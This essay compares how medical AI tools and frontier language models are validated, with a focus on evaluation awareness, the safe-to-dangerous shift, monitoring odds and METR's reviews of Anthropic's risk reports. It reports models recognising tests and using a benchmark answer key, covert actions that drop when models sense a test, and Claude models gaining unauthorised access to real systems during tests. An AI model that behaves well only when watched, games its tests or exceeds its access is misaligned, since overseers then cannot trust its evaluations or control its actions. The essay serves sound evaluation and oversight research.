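| Ability | The model can find this kind of software flaw | The claim stands, because the model did it in the test |
| Rate | The model acts deceptively in 5% of tasks | At most a range, if the direction of the difference is known |
| Limit | The model acts deceptively in no more than 10% of tasks | The claim may be false |
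| Any claim about a task that exists only as a test | The model scores 80% on a competition | Nobody can say, because there is no ordinary use to compare |

Models sometimes recognise tests. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the test, found the answer key and used it. According to its system card, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned recognising a test in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic researchers who examined models' internal activity found signs of recognition in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and 16% of a test for destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. The 9% and the 26% come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't show how much recognition goes unmentioned.

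Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model changed its behaviour, but work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside testing group, provides more direct evidence. After the researchers trained models to stop acting covertly, the models did so less often in tests, but they also became more aware of their situation. Covert actions increased when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested and decreased when they introduced such reasoning, so part of the improvement probably came from recognising the tests. The rate of covert actions in ordinary use remains unknown, because the researchers measured it only in tests, even when they suppressed that reasoning.

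Signs that a model recognizes a test can make a clean result hard to interpret. Ivanov quotes the Opus 4.6 system card on Apollo's early testing. Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

Anthropic argues that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its alignment tests. Mowshowitz thinks it undermines them much more if the model really is dangerous, and a calculation supports him. Suppose an acceptable model always passes a set of tests, and a dangerous model that can't recognise them passes 10% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is acceptable by 10. If a dangerous model can recognise the tests and therefore passes 80% of the time, a pass multiplies those odds by only 1.25.

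Medical models can also respond to context, as the hip-fracture model did to the type of scanner. In both cases there is a lack of overlap, because a feature that affects the system's behaviour is distributed differently in tests and in use. But a hospital can collect X-rays from another scanner, whereas a frontier developer has to make a test that looks like real use. Replaying real conversations partly achieves this. Anthropic still found signs of evaluation awareness in some of its simulated deployments in 2026, and says that such simulations are never perfect replicas of real use.

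### Tests that have to be safe

Some alignment researchers think that no amount of realism can completely solve this problem. Their argument, which they call the safe-to-dangerous shift, runs as follows:

1. Before release, testers have to prevent an untrusted model from doing serious harm, so they limit what it can affect.
2. To be useful after release, the model needs some power to affect the world, which also gives it some power to do harm.
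3. This difference remains even if the messages, files and tools in the test look exactly like real ones.
4. A capable enough model with harmful goals could therefore behave well unless it was confident that its actions would have real effects. It wouldn't have to recognise every real situation, only a few good opportunities.

The same obstacle makes evaluation awareness hard to measure. To check whether a measure is accurate, researchers need to know how the model behaves in real use, which they can't observe before release.

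In medicine, researchers can often use a silent trial to check a system's predictions without letting them affect anyone. But if a system might fail by taking a harmful action, such as deleting files, testers who block the action have to simulate its consequences. Some medical systems share this difficulty. If software chooses insulin doses, past records show what happened at the doses doctors gave, but not at the different ones the software would have chosen.

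One reply to the argument is that it assumes a very capable adversary, and current models have limits. Testers could ask skilled people to look for signs that distinguish a test from real use. If they find none, a model of roughly human ability may not find any either. This is probably the strongest reply for now, but it will weaken as models improve, and people can rule out only the signs they think to look for.

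Another proposal is to build two sets of safe tasks, one that looks like a test and one that looks like real use. If the model can't tell the two sets apart, and they are easier to tell apart than real tests and real use, the developer has some reassurance that the model can't tell real tests from real use either. The second condition is hard to establish, because a single overlooked clue, such as a date later than any used in testing, could give real use away.

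Developers can also examine a model's internal activity for plans to behave differently when the stakes are real. Critics respond that training could produce simple habits with the same effect but no explicit plan. Another option is to extend a model's powers gradually, starting with closely monitored use inside the company, which Mowshowitz considers valuable. Each stage resembles the next more closely than a laboratory test resembles full release. But a model that misbehaved only when it could gain a lot might still pass every early stage.

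A test can do harm even when its designers intended it to be safe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave the models real internet access. Because of those instructions, the incidents are weak evidence of what the models would do if they knew the targets were real.

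### Mistakes nobody can undo

Monitoring suits medical tools whose mistakes affect one patient at a time. If the eye-screening tool misses someone, that person may permanently lose their sight, but the clinic can count the mistake, pause the tool and protect later patients. The calculation of whether to use the tool or wait also had a known worst case, in which the clinic missed all 50 ill people. If one failure by a frontier model could cause a catastrophe, pausing it after several failures would be too late.

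Anthropic's risk report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. For most reversible threats that arise inside the company, it argues that a misaligned model would have to make several attempts to cause a catastrophe, and that staff would probably notice at least one and respond. Suppose monitoring catches 20% of attempts. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of catching at least one is:

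1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

If a single attempt is enough, the chance of catching it is only 20%, and catching it helps only if someone can still stop it. The 89% also falls sharply if the attempts aren't independent, for example because they all happen where there is no monitoring. Anthropic thinks its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from irreversible threats too, but Mowshowitz finds that part of the argument unconvincing.

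The objection applies mainly to models that can act without close supervision on systems where a single action could do widespread damage. Most failures of frontier models are not of this kind. A wrong answer about tuberculosis treatment can seriously harm one patient, but the developer can find out how often such answers occur and correct the model, so monitored use is as reasonable in these cases as it is for many medical tools.

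### What a developer has that a clinic lacks

Frontier developers do have a large advantage over the clinic in the amount of data they hold. OpenAI could replay over a million conversations, while the smaller rural hospital in Tennessee had fewer than 2,000 cases in a year. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other work for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This second search found the four incidents already known and no others as serious.

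A developer can also repeat an experiment on the same case. A patient either goes to hospital in a given month or doesn't, and nobody can rerun that month with the patient living in the city. A developer can send a model the same request 1,000 times, remove one clue that it is being tested, and send the request another 1,000 times. If harmful replies rise from 5% to 10%, the change is very unlikely to be chance. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend removing such clues one at a time to find out which affect behaviour. They also cite a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models' scores for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user asked a question. A developer can measure such an effect without knowing whether the model recognised a test.

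The third advantage is access to the model's internals. In the farming county, the main unknown is how local patients differ, which examining the software can't reveal. For a frontier model, part of the unknown is in the model itself, so its internal activity can provide evidence that its answers don't. The methods are still imperfect, and a sign that a model has recognised a test doesn't show what it will do as a result.

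These advantages belong mainly to the developer. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, extensive access to information on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors. A hospital that buys a model from Anthropic can read METR's conclusions but can't fully check the reasons for them.

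### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic concluded in its risk report that the models it had on 15 July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that conclusion for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

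They were much less satisfied with the methods. They thought the evidence fell well short of what Anthropic would need to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that the same methods would detect a higher risk. They also had a lower opinion of Anthropic's monitoring because of material missing from the public version than they would have had from the public evidence alone.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say none of their conclusions changed when Anthropic reviewed the text.

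A clinic could call a medical tool safe for a similar reason. Suppose the nurse in the farming county phones every patient she is worried about and treats the admission score as an extra. Errors in the score do little harm, and the clinic can truthfully report no incidents. If the clinic later cuts her hours and has her phone only the patients the score flags, the same errors could leave ill people without help. The earlier lack of incidents would have shown that little depended on the score, not that the score was accurate.

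In both cases, the risk may be low now. But the clinic can choose to keep relying little on the score, while a frontier developer is trying to make its models more capable, which removes the reason for reassurance. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low for the July models, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

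Real use can provide another reason for confidence. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. Its main disagreement was that it thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment tests. Public use partly avoids this problem, but a few weeks without a major incident can't rule out rare failures.

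Medicine also has a more settled way to resolve such disagreements, because researchers can follow patients and see who falls ill. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful models might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but she thinks it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them.

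### What each field could borrow

Frontier developers could adopt the model-card entry that gives each missing group its own row, marked "not tested". For a language model, the rows could include languages, types of customers, and tasks the model is newly able to perform. Companies building products on the model could run their own local validation, as hospitals can. They could also decide before launch which results would make them pause a product.

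Another useful medical practice is to check cases that the system cleared, as the eye-screening programme in Tamil Nadu did. Checking a random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts that Anthropic's first scan didn't flag would help show what the scan missed. The sample would have to be large, because finding no misses in 3,000 transcripts would still be compatible with about 470,000 misses in the rest.

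Medical evaluators could in turn check whether their tests work, as Kaur wants AI laboratories to do. A hospital could run its stress tests on a model known to rely on scanner type and see whether they detect the fault. Vendors could also follow OpenAI by recording a forecast before release and publishing how far off it was.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that auditors print a developer's original claim beside the narrower one that the evidence supports. On a medical model card, "suitable for adults in primary care" might appear beside "tested on adults at one city hospital". They also warn that if the developer alone defines ordinary use, auditors can end up approving whatever the developer already planned. A medical vendor that chooses only the best-equipped rural hospitals for its tests creates the same problem. In both fields, the people who will use the system should help choose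 the test conditions, because they know which of their cases the developer has probably missed.
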